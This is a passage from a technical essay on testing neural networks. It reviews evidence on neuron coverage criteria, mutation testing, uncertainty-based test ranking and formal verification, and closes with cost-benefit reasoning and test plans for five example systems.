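Similar problems affect the finer criteria. For LeNet-5, k-multisection coverage was 90.7% with 10 sections per neuron and 59.1% with 1,000. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) write in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* that the criterion's developers did not study how the number of sections affects it. Usman and colleagues also report top-k coverage of 82.4% for k = 10 but 4.9% for k = 1,000. By definition, a larger k cannot lower the score, so their tool probably calculates something else for large k. Anyone comparing published figures needs to check the software as well as the name of the criterion.

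### Evidence from altered images

These objections would matter less if tests with higher coverage reliably found more faults. DeepXplore gave one reason to expect this, suggesting that adversarial examples exploit parts of a network that training left unused. Later studies that proposed new criteria mostly tested them on adversarial examples.

Usman and colleagues took 1,000 digit images and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial examples, using pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage rose under 10 of the 14 criteria and settings they tried. At most one of the original tests took any given neuron above its recorded maximum, but after the replacement as many as 69 tests did so for one neuron.

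Boundary criteria are clearly sensitive to such images. But changes that large are easy to see, and a criterion that detects strange images doesn't necessarily detect faults. Usman and colleagues also used a network with a backdoor that made it read any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. When they added images with the square, coverage rose under only five of the 14 settings and fell under four.

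They also checked whether coverage reflects variety. At a threshold of 0, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% neuron coverage, the same as 800 images of all ten digits. However, the varied set scored highest in 11 of the 14 settings, so the finer criteria reflect variety better than plain neuron coverage does.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain why success in finding adversarial examples can be misleading evidence for coverage criteria. They found such examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it. A tool that searches for errors will therefore find some wherever it searches. It may also increase coverage, but Li and colleagues attribute its success to the search for errors. They present their short paper as a preliminary exploration.

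### Does coverage identify robust models?

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks, attacked each in three ways, and retrained each network separately on the three resulting sets of adversarial examples to produce another 75. They then measured coverage with one fixed test set for digits and another for CIFAR-10.

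The study measured robustness in two ways and did not count faults. One measure, CLEVER, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the model's answer. The other gives an upper bound on how quickly the output can change as the input changes. Neuron coverage had a Kendall correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with CLEVER, and no significant correlation with the other measure. Kendall correlation compares models in pairs, so a value of −0.29 means that, leaving ties aside, the model with higher coverage was less robust in about 65% of pairs.

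The only positive correlation with CLEVER, a robustness score, was a weak one for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10. When Dong and colleagues added adversarial examples to the tests, the resulting increases in coverage were not associated with greater robustness in the retrained models either.

This is good evidence against using coverage to choose a model, which Usman and colleagues suggest developers could do, but weaker evidence against using it to choose tests. Dong and colleagues kept the tests fixed and changed the model, whereas a tester usually has one model and wants to know which tests will find its faults.

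### Do suites with higher coverage find more faults?

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) investigated this question in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. For each model, they drew 60 random test suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared suites of the same size. Keeping the size fixed matters because a larger suite will usually have both higher coverage and more failures, even if coverage itself predicts nothing.

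The study grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, since 50 similar errors may have one cause. The clustering used 512 features of each image, extracted with VGG-16, a standard image network, along with the image's correct and predicted labels. It produced between 85 and 187 faults per model.

To check this definition, they retrained two of the models, each time on 85% of the images in one large cluster. On average, the retrained versions of one model correctly classified 67% of the remaining images in the chosen cluster, but only 28% of those in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to reflect partly separate problems.

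Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tested geometric diversity, which depends only on the images. If each row of a matrix V holds the features of one image in the suite S,

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

The determinant of the feature vectors' Gram matrix, which holds their pairwise dot products, is the square of the volume the vectors span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while the near-duplicates (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) give only 0.01.

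The results below are Spearman correlations with the number of faults found, where 1 means that both measures rank the suites identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. They cover two digit classifiers, a clothing classifier and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, each at five suite sizes.

| Measure | Lowest | Average of 20 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
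| Top-k coverage | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Diversity was the better and more consistent indicator. Neuron coverage correlated statistically significantly in only two of the 20 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Top-k coverage did better, with significant correlations at three of the five sizes on CIFAR-10. Even a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings, so a diverse suite can easily find fewer faults than a less diverse one.

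The comparison may also favour diversity, because the diversity score and the fault clusters both rely on VGG-16's features, and a suite that is spread out in those features is more likely to reach clusters defined by them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested a related concern on two models and found that suites reaching more clusters of images in general did not find more faults, which reduces the concern but does not remove it. In preliminary experiments that counted misclassified images directly, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count, so the advantage of diversity depends on how the tester defines a fault.

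All these suites were random samples. The relationship may change when testers raise coverage on purpose, as in the experiments by Piat and colleagues and in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

### What defenders of coverage propose

Some researchers accept much of this criticism but blame the choice of criterion. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures coverage of decision paths instead of individual neurons. For each input, the method works backwards from the model's answer to estimate how much each neuron contributed, and the most important neurons in each layer form the path. It then groups the paths of similar training examples. A test raises coverage if it follows a different path, or a similar path with different neuron values.

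These paths are more clearly connected to the model's answer than a count of active neurons is. Blocking the neurons on an input's path changed the prediction in 98.9% of cases on average. To test whether coverage responds to errors, Xie and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with misclassified ones. Path coverage mostly rose with the number of errors, whether these were adversarial examples or natural mistakes. Two older criteria, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, also rose with natural mistakes.

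Path coverage also tended to be higher when a suite's predictions were spread more evenly across the classes, with an average correlation of about 0.9 for suites of 500 images. This would help a tester avoid a suite made up almost entirely of images from one class, such as dogs. But neither experiment shows that a suite with higher path coverage finds more distinct faults than another random suite of the same size.

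Byun and colleagues object that many researchers test for the wrong faults. Mistaking a mule for a donkey is a different problem from mistaking a donkey for a cat after an attacker has altered the picture. They compare this to the difference between checking whether software does its job and trying to break into it. The objection weakens much of the early evidence for coverage, and also the evidence against it from Dong and colleagues, whose measures concern small changes to inputs.

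Byun and colleagues looked for ordinary mistakes by selecting tests from large pools of new and naturally corrupted images. On digits and CIFAR-10, no criterion based only on the network's structure was meaningfully better than random selection. Their input-domain criterion did no better on CIFAR-10 and worse on digits. But on images for predicting steering angles, its finer version scored 2.3 to 3.7 times as high as random selection at revealing failures. The steering images came from different conditions than the training data, so input-domain coverage may be most useful when a model moves to a new setting.

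Byun and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which ranked tests by how uncertain the model was about its answer and ran the most uncertain ones first. On all nine models, this ranking alone revealed more failures than any coverage criterion, whether or not the criterion was combined with the ranking. However, it can miss failures where the model is confident but wrong. Coverage could still help by forcing the tester to include inputs with low uncertainty. Yan (2020) likewise found that structural and non-structural criteria complement each other.

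### Coverage for language models

The same definitions apply to language models, but neuron coverage is likely to be even less informative for them. The network processes every token (a word or part of a word) separately, so each neuron has about 500 chances to cross the threshold during a 500-token answer. A few long answers could therefore cover most of the neurons while testing only a few kinds of request.

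The finer criteria also require a lot of storage. Byun and colleagues calculate that, for a network with 100 million neurons, recording which of 100 sections each neuron reaches takes 1.25 GB per test.

The comparison with code works better for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Tests can't reveal faults in an expert they never run. Counting how often the tests use each expert takes little compute and could reveal a gap in the tests, although an expert that runs once may still fail on the next input.

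For most teams, a list of tasks, languages, tools and types of user is probably a better starting point. A customer-service model with 20 tasks, five languages and two types of user has 200 combinations. If the team has no tests of refund requests in Portuguese, it knows which tests to write.

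## What happens when coverage becomes a target

A team can use a coverage figure to find what it hasn't tested, such as refund requests in Portuguese. It can also use the figure to guide a test generator, keeping each new test that raises coverage. A manager can use the figure to decide whether to release a model, for example by requiring 90% neuron coverage.

Using coverage to find gaps requires the least evidence, because somebody can look at a gap and judge whether it matters even if coverage predicts nothing. Using it to guide a tool works only if tests that raise coverage also tend to expose more faults. Using it as a release rule requires the strongest evidence, because high coverage would have to mean that few faults remain. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested 210 combinations of model, criterion and suite size and found that significant positive correlations between coverage and faults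 were rare. Coverage is also a poor substitute for measuring other qualities, such as fairness. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a study that found only weak correlations between coverage and fairness.

### How a weak link breaks

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. The braking network is an example of how this can happen to neuron coverage.

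Suppose each test suite consists of one random reading from the region where braking is compulsory. About 20% of these suites activate both neurons, and 1 in 60 of those exposes the fault. Suites that activate only one neuron never expose it, so higher coverage weakly predicts better fault detection. Now suppose a tool takes each suite with lower coverage and raises the speed until h2 is just above 0. Every suite then has 100% neuron coverage. But because the tool makes only the smallest change that raises coverage, the altered readings lie just past the line d + v = 1, where the score is about 0.5 or more and the system correctly brakes. Only 1 suite in 300 exposes the fault, the same share as before.

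For ordinary software, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014, *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*) found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and fault detection among test suites with the same number of tests. They advised developers to use coverage to find poorly tested code, but not as a quality target.

### Attacks that also try to activate more neurons

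In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised coverage on purpose and examined the resulting tests. They started from two adversarial attacks, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that makes the model err. They then added a term that rewards the attack for activating more neurons. With this term, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

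α · L(f(x + δ), c) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

where *c* is the correct answer. The attack's loss L, weighted by α, falls as the model moves towards an error, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the input. In the new term, outₗ stands for the neuron outputs in layer *l*, U is a uniform distribution, and div measures how far the outputs are from uniform. The term is smallest when all neurons in a layer are equally active, so reducing it tends to switch on inactive neurons. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with fooling the model.

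The experiment used four networks for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering. The smallest of the eight had 478 neurons and the largest more than 563,000. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 suites by varying λ, the attack settings and the layer whose neurons the term affected. Each suite began as 100 images divided evenly among the classes. At an activation threshold of 0.2, the term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% relative to the original images.

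They then checked whether suites with higher coverage fooled the model more often, looked more natural, and led to a more even spread of predictions across the classes. They measured naturalness with two standard scores for computer-generated images. For each question, they calculated 64 correlations and called one strong if it was at least 0.7.

| What they compared with neuron coverage | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
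|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the model | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The first row makes coverage look worse than the underlying numbers do. About a third of those 64 correlations were at least weakly positive. Averaged over the networks, the correlation was within 0.1 of zero for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the correlation was close to 0.6 at three thresholds for one CIFAR-10 network, but fell to −0.83 at a threshold of 0 for the other. The results are therefore better evidence that the link is unreliable than that it is harmful, but a tester with a new network has no way of knowing whether the correlation will be positive or negative.

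The attack's success rate is clearer evidence that the added term made the attack less effective. The rate averaged 65% without the term, 53% when λ was 1, and 35% when λ was 100,000. Some drop is unsurprising, since the attack was being optimized for two goals at once. But if activating more neurons were a good way to find errors, progress on either goal should have helped with the other.

Another experiment shows how a tool can raise coverage without making tests more varied. The researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, to 0.34, but the network now classified 45% of the images as "8". Images of 8s activate more of this network's neurons than images of most other digits, so the algorithm could raise coverage by making other digits look like 8s to the network. The altered images exposed errors, but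 many were the same error of classifying another digit as an 8.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined tests from two other tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found similar problems. In many of the test images, the tools had turned a driving scene completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer by such an image, so a model's wrong answer to it isn't a fault.

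Full neuron coverage would be a weak goal even if every neuron responded to one meaningful feature. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both gives 100% coverage, so the test suite can leave out a stop sign on an empty road. With *n* neurons there are 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the one in which every neuron is active is enough for full coverage.

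The researchers state that they found a lack of correlation, and that this doesn't establish anything about causes. They warn against using neuron coverage as the goal of test generation, but they don't call it useless. They counted only successful attacks as faults, so the experiment doesn't show how coverage relates to mistakes on ordinary images.

### Coverage compared with gradient search

Simpler methods can find errors more reliably than coverage-guided tools. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that randomly alters images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and uses coverage to guide the search. They generated 1,000 images with each method for each of eight models. On each of seven models, at least 99.8% of PGD's images fooled the model, compared with between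 61.7% and 94.4% of DeepHunter's. The exception was a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, which was fooled by 94.4% of DeepHunter's images and 88.7% of PGD's.

This comparison shows that gradients are effective, but it can't isolate the effect of coverage because the two tools also alter images differently. Yan and colleagues came closer to isolating it by changing the gradient attack to limit any change in coverage during the search. The attack still succeeded almost every time, so an attack can find many errors without raising coverage.

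DeepHunter finds errors that gradient attacks miss. On three networks that read house numbers, retraining with DeepHunter's images raised accuracy on such images by 5 to 7 percentage points, but accuracy under PGD, a gradient attack, stayed at or below 1.1%. Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy under PGD to between 44.6% and 50.6%, but lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images by about 5 points. A developer who expects tilted or blurred pictures should therefore test with them, but can create them without measuring coverage.

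Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with an additional gradient attack and a data set of satellite images. Gradient attacks again found significantly more errors. To test coverage more directly, the researchers divided the altered images that the model misclassified into those that raised coverage and those that didn't. They retrained models on one group or the other and compared the results on 11 measures of robustness. None differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.079. This gives no reason to prefer the images that raise coverage, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally useful.

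Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, asked a similar question about a network that finds people in crowds. They counted an altered image as a bug if the network's precision on it fell to at most 60%, or in some runs 30%, of its precision on the original. For some models, the altered image also had to produce higher coverage than the original. They then added these images to the training data and retrained the network.

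| Images used for retraining | Gain under attack, coverage required | Gain under attack, coverage ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Natural changes, such as brightness | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial changes | 63.5% | 67.2% |

These are relative gains in average precision on adversarial images. The coverage requirement meant that Pavlitskaya and colleagues had to measure coverage for every image, but it brought no benefit. The models trained without it did slightly better, though the gaps may be due to chance, because only two models in each row ignored coverage. The requirement also rules out some bugs, which may have left fewer images for retraining.

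*DeepHunter* (2018) is more positive. It generated tests on one version of a model and used them to compare two other versions whose relative quality was known. The results mostly agreed with the known order. This is a sensible use of generated tests, but a tester could credit coverage with the success only after showing that the same image changes work less well without coverage.

### NLC, a criterion without thresholds

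Some of these problems come from counting a neuron as simply active or inactive. Yuan and colleagues introduced NLC, short for Neural Coverage, in 2023 to avoid this. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary over a test suite and how they vary together. For a layer *l* with *m* neurons,

NLCₗ = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons *i* and *j*. When *i* and *j* are the same neuron, this is the neuron's variance. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet eight requirements, including that it should describe continuous outputs, take account of correlations between neurons and leave no settings for the tester to choose. The last of these would stop a tester from improving the figure by picking a convenient threshold.

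Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion at all. Adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

even though the larger suite contains every test in the smaller one.

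Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by updating the score only when a test raises it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of +5 and −5 come first, the variance goes from 0 to 25 and then to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the other two tests don't raise it. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each of three networks on two data sets. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A tester could avoid the dependence on order by calculating the covariances once over the whole suite, but then extra tests could lower the score again.

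In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer also supplied more than 89% of the sum over layers, so the total reflects little of the rest of the network. Layers with larger outputs have larger variances, so they add more to the sum even when they are no more important. Multiplying h2 in the braking network by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 but need not change any decision. A developer can therefore still raise the figure without improving the tests, even after the threshold is removed.

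NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't tell from the score how much testing remains. Yuan and colleagues answer that coverage of neural networks isn't directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should try to make NLC as large as possible. Kim and colleagues reply that this leaves developers with no stopping point. They accept that NLC can help a tool generate tests, and they consider Yuan and colleagues' experiment with that use well designed.

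Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, helped develop surprise coverage, a competing criterion. But anyone can check the four-test example by hand, and it is enough to show that a manager shouldn't set a minimum NLC for release.

### What testing standards require

Standards for ordinary safety-critical software do use coverage. The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for the most critical programs and less demanding code coverage for others. But developers have to write their tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the developers have to find out why. A requirement or a test may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Investigating the gap is much safer than letting a tool generate inputs until coverage reaches 100%.

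Standards bodies have not set a comparable minimum for neuron coverage. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI-based systems, gives guidance, not requirements. The 2021 AI testing syllabus from ISTQB, an organisation that certifies software testers, describes neuron coverage and several related criteria but doesn't set a threshold for release. The syllabus notes that very few tests can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, so the figure is most useful for identifying test suites that fall short of that level.

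A supplier who promises "95% neuron coverage" is meeting a target that the supplier or customer chose. The customer would learn more by asking which requirements the tests cover and how many tests failed.

### Covering requirements and scenarios

One alternative is to count requirements and situations instead of neurons. For the braking network, a tester can follow an old rule of software testing and try the extremes of each input range. Running the network on the four corners of the region where braking is compulsory gives scores of 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1. The last score, at d = 0.2 and v = 1, exposes the fault. These four tests, chosen from the specification, find a fault that tests with full neuron coverage can miss, though they would miss a fault in the middle of the region.

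When nobody can list the situations by hand, a tool can use features that a network extracts from the inputs, as Byun and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues report that a similar method, input distribution coverage, correlates strongly with fault detection. But that correlation could weaken if a tool generated inputs just to fill the missing combinations.

People can game a list of scenarios too. A team that has to test for a cyclist in rain and darkness could tick off the combination after one test in light drizzle under a street lamp. Requiring several independent tests for each combination makes this harder. Reporting the failure rate for each combination helps more, because a tick shows only that somebody ran a test. When an incident reveals a situation missing from the list, the team should add it. This lowers the coverage figure, so a manager who rewards a high figure gives the team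 a reason to leave the situation out.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether a test suite can detect deliberately planted faults, as in the experiments with Weka. A tester makes altered copies of a program, called mutants, and runs the suite on each. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test reveals the change.

The repaired braking network has a weight of 3. One mutant changes this weight back to 4, and another changes the constant from −0.1 to −0.3. A test at d = 0.1, v = 0.95 gives 100% neuron coverage, but both mutants survive it because they still brake. At d = 0.2, v = 1, both mutants have a score of −0.1 and fail to brake, so this one test kills both. Mutation testing can therefore distinguish a strong test from a weak one when both have the same neuron coverage.

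A third mutant, with a weight of 2, always brakes when it must. No test of the specification can kill it, because it contains no fault. Testers have to recognise such mutants or accept a score below 100%, and recognising them may be as hard as verifying the network.

For larger models, changing one weight at random often makes little difference. DeepCrime, a mutation tool, instead plants mistakes like those developers make when they write or configure training code. These mutants are closer to real faults, but each one requires training a model. Because training is partly random, the tester may have to train several copies to separate the effect of the planted mistake from ordinary variation.

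Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to create 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The original test images killed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images that had not changed the model's answers killed 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed in their evaluation of NLC that such images make a weaker suite. A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it is a reason to measure a suite's strength instead of assuming it.

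A mutation score is harder to inflate than neuron coverage, because a test counts only when it reveals a difference in behaviour. The score can still be misleading if the planted faults are easy to detect or unlike real ones. A team that tunes its tests to a fixed set of mutants should keep another set aside to check them, as developers hold back data when they train a model.

### Running the most uncertain tests first

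Many teams have plenty of unlabeled inputs and too little money to label them all. They need to decide which to label first, and coverage is only one way to choose. DeepGini ranks inputs by how uncertain the model is. If the model gives probability pᵢ to class *i*, the score is

G(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

If a model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the score is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. If it gives each 50%, the score is 0.5. A team with 10,000 images and money for 500 labels would label the 500 images with the highest scores. Scoring requires running the model once per image, without recording neuron activity. Byun and colleagues also ranked tests by uncertainty, and their results support the general approach.

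The ranking is useful for finding faults, but the failure rate among the top 500 images will usually be much higher than the rate in service. To estimate the rate in service, the team has to label a random sample too. That sample may also include high-confidence errors, which DeepGini puts at the bottom of the list.

The uncertainty score would be as poor a target as neuron coverage. Suppose a model assigns two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%, which gives a score of 0.48. If a developer triples the raw outputs from which the model calculates these probabilities, the probabilities become about 77% and 23%, and the score falls to 0.35. But the model's answer for each image stays the same, so it makes just as many mistakes.

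## Choosing and combining the methods

Few teams have the resources to use every method on every model. A specialist who spends a week designing an attack can't spend that week designing scenarios, so the team has to compare what each method is likely to contribute.

### When a method pays for itself

A method is worth using when

p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that it finds a harmful fault that the team's other tests would miss, L is the loss that the team avoids by finding the fault, and C is the total cost of specification, computing and triage.

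Whether a method is worth its cost depends largely on the loss it could prevent. Suppose a method costs €40,000. To break even, it needs a 2% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause a loss of €2 million. If the loss would be only €50,000, it needs an 80% chance, and the team would probably do better to spend the money elsewhere. The loss should include harm to other people, such as pedestrians or rejected loan applicants, even if the developer never has to pay for it.

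A method can find many faults and still have a low *p* if existing tests already find most of them. Suppose a team plants 100 faults in copies of its model. Its existing tests find 60 and a new method finds 80, but only 20 of those 80 were missed by the existing tests. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the real model has a harmful fault, and that real faults resemble the planted ones, *p* is 10% × 20/100 = 2%. Counting all 80 faults would give 8%.

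A test method usually costs less after its first use. If €34,000 of the €40,000 pays for writing the specification and scripts, rerunning the tests on the next version costs €6,000, and the break-even threshold for a €2 million loss drops from 2% to 0.3%. Rerunning existing tests is therefore often a better use of money than adding a new method.

Teams have to estimate most of these quantities themselves. Research papers often report computing time and the number of violations, but seldom the staff time spent on specifications and triage.

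### What comparative and industrial studies have measured

Ahuja and colleagues review five techniques for testing image models, but their experiment covers only metamorphic and mutation testing. Their network classified 99.26% of unaltered handwritten digits correctly, but 57.04% at a rotation setting of 90 degrees and 17% at the largest shift setting. A digit shifted that far may be partly outside the picture, so some of these errors could be false alarms. However, networks trained on similarly altered images classified 98.45% of the rotated digits and 86.82% of the shifted ones correctly, so most of the altered images were still readable.

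The results for combined changes are less trustworthy because the study reports 99.32% accuracy on digits that were both rotated and shifted, higher than for either change alone. Two rows of the results may be swapped.

For mutation testing, Ahuja and colleagues damaged the trained network, for example by shuffling some of its weights. At a damage rate of 1%, accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 97.0% for all five kinds of damage. At 10%, shuffling cut it to 66.1%. These figures measure how sensitive the network is to damage, not which technique finds more real faults. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the techniques complement each other, but they base this mainly on which problems each one can address.

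Narrower comparisons give this conclusion better support. Cho and colleagues found that metamorphic relations missed most of the wrong answers that labels revealed, but exposed some faults that the labels could not. Yan and colleagues found that training models against gradient attacks did not protect them from tilted and blurred images, and vice versa. Neither study ran all four families of methods on one model with the same budget, so they can't rank the methods in general.

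There is less evidence from companies. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) reviewed 141 studies published up to the end of 2020. Testing was the most popular subject, but engineers had only prototypes and proposals "with weak experimental proof". Giray called for more experiments and case studies, ideally in industry. Verification tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't help a manager estimate how many weeks the specification will take. Advice about which method to try first therefore rests partly on judgement.

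### Five questions, in order

1. Can the team state the right output for a whole region of inputs, and is the network small or its input low-dimensional? If both are true, exhaustive runs or formal verification may settle the requirement for the whole region. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York, consider proof promising for well-specified systems but unsuitable for camera and lidar perception. In a larger system, the team can still verify a small part with a clear rule, such as the braking step after perception.

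2. Does anyone gain when the model fails? If so, the team needs a threat model and adversarial tests that match it. If not, a short gradient search may still be a cheap way to find faults, but there is little reason to pay a specialist for an adaptive attack.

3. Which input changes have a known effect on the right answer? Each one is a candidate for a metamorphic relation. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, another York page with the same title, recommend choosing changes that mean something in the system's setting. For a car, robustness to weather matters more than robustness to image contrast.

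4. What remains for labelled and scenario tests? Usually a great deal remains, including whether ordinary answers are right. When there are too many combinations of conditions, the team can use combinatorial testing, which assumes that most faults depend on only two or three conditions at once. The earlier scenario of a child behind a van, with ten details of five values each, has only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. They would still miss a fault that needs four conditions together.

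5. Where does coverage show gaps? The team compares its tests with its list of requirements, situations and types of user, and adds tests where a gap matters. Neuron coverage comes last, if the team uses it at all.

The order matters because the early answers can save work later. If a proof covers a region, testers don't need to attack the same property there. They can also derive metamorphic relations from a threat model. For example, if renaming a program doesn't change what it does, a malware filter should classify it the same way under either name. Labels come fourth because people have to supply them, and coverage comes last because it is used to find gaps in an existing test suite.

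### Cheap searches before expensive proofs

Ashmore and colleagues recommend both tests and formal verification but don't say which to run first. A simple calculation favours starting with a search for violations. Suppose a search costs *s*, a proof attempt costs *v*, and the search has a probability *q* of finding a violation. Searching first costs s + (1 − q)·v on average, while going straight to the proof costs *v*. Searching first is therefore cheaper when

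s < q·v

In the 2026 verification competition, the basic entry SuperSimple found violations in 1,007 of 3,373 instances, or about 30%. At that rate, a search is worthwhile if it takes less than 30% of the computation of a proof attempt. A short gradient search on a small network normally takes far less. If a network has already passed many searches, the chance that another will find a violation, *q*, may be close to 0, and the team can go straight to the proof.

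The best verifiers already include such a search. A separate one is most useful while engineers are still writing the specification, because a badly written property often fails within seconds. A sensible sequence is to test the corners of the region, then random inputs, and then run a gradient search from several starting points. If none of these finds a violation, engineers can try simple bounds and use a complete verifier only when the bounds are too loose to prove the property.

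### Test plans for five systems

These plans assume a typical version of each system. The choices follow from the five questions, but the cost column is a judgement because the studies above don't measure the plans' costs.

| System | Main methods | Claim they support | Main cost | Why omit the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance controller | Exhaustive runs or formal verification, then closed-loop analysis | No input in the stated regions breaks the listed properties, and no collision occurs under the stated assumptions about motion | Engineers' time to write the properties and the model of motion | Separate attacks, metamorphic tests and coverage would only sample inputs that the proof covers |
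| Pedestrian detector | Closed-loop scenarios, labelled recordings, metamorphic tests | The miss rate is below a limit in each tested condition, and simulated collisions are rare | Labels and simulation | Nobody can write a full specification to prove, attacks matter only if somebody would interfere with signs or sensors, and neuron coverage doesn't identify missing road conditions |
| Malware filter | Adversarial tests with working malware, labelled files newer than the training data | Testers with stated knowledge, tools and time got a measured share of malware past the filter | Specialists' time | Updates soon make a proof obsolete, the attacks already use the relevant metamorphic relations, and neuron coverage doesn't measure evasion |
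| Credit-scoring model | Proof or metamorphic tests of how the score moves, labelled outcomes for each group | The score moves the right way when listed facts change, and the error rates among past borrowers are known | Agreement on the rules, and waiting for loans to be repaid | Tiny changes to every input don't resemble what applicants can falsify, and many scoring models have no neurons to cover |
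| Language-model assistant | Red-teaming, labelled tasks, paraphrase tests | Testers with stated access and a stated number of attempts caused the recorded breaches, and the assistant completed a measured share of tasks | People's time to attack the system and judge answers | The model is too large to verify and has no complete specification, and a few long answers can activate most neurons |

Expensive verification can pay for itself on the collision-avoidance controller because the possible loss is so large. If a collision would cost €100 million, €40,000 of verification breaks even with a 0.04% chance of preventing one. The team should check each property against the designers' lookup table, then run the exhaustive test or proof, and then analyse the closed loop. If somebody could feed the aircraft false positions, the team also needs a separate threat model for the sensors.

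Labels will probably take a large share of the pedestrian detector's budget. Suppose the limit is one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, and the team wants to show that the detector meets it in each of eight combinations of light and weather. By the rule of three, the team needs 3,000 independent encounters without a miss for each combination, or 24,000 in all. At an invented price of €2 per encounter, the labels cost €48,000. Testing all eight combinations as one group would reduce this to €6,000, but the average could hide a high miss rate on rainy nights. Failures in metamorphic tests can help the team decide what to record next.

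A malware team should test on files that appeared after the training data, because a random split would put close variants of the same malware in both the training and test sets. It also has to run each altered file in an isolated environment to check that it still does its damage. Suppose testers alter 200 malicious files, 50 of them stop working, and 30 of the other 150 get past the filter. The evasion rate is 30/150 = 20%. Counting the broken files as files the filter caught would lower the rate to 15%. The team also needs a large sample of harmless files to measure how often the filter wrongly blocks them, because a filter that scans 10 million harmless files a day and blocks 0.1% of them blocks 10,000 a day.

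For some credit-scoring models, developers can prove in minutes that a higher income never lowers the score. The proof is simple if the score is a weighted sum, income has a positive weight and the other inputs stay the same. If the model also uses the ratio of debt to income, which falls when income rises, the proof still holds if that ratio has a negative weight, because a lower ratio then raises the score. Developers can often impose such rules during training on models built from many decision trees. For other models, they can test the rules on pairs of applications.

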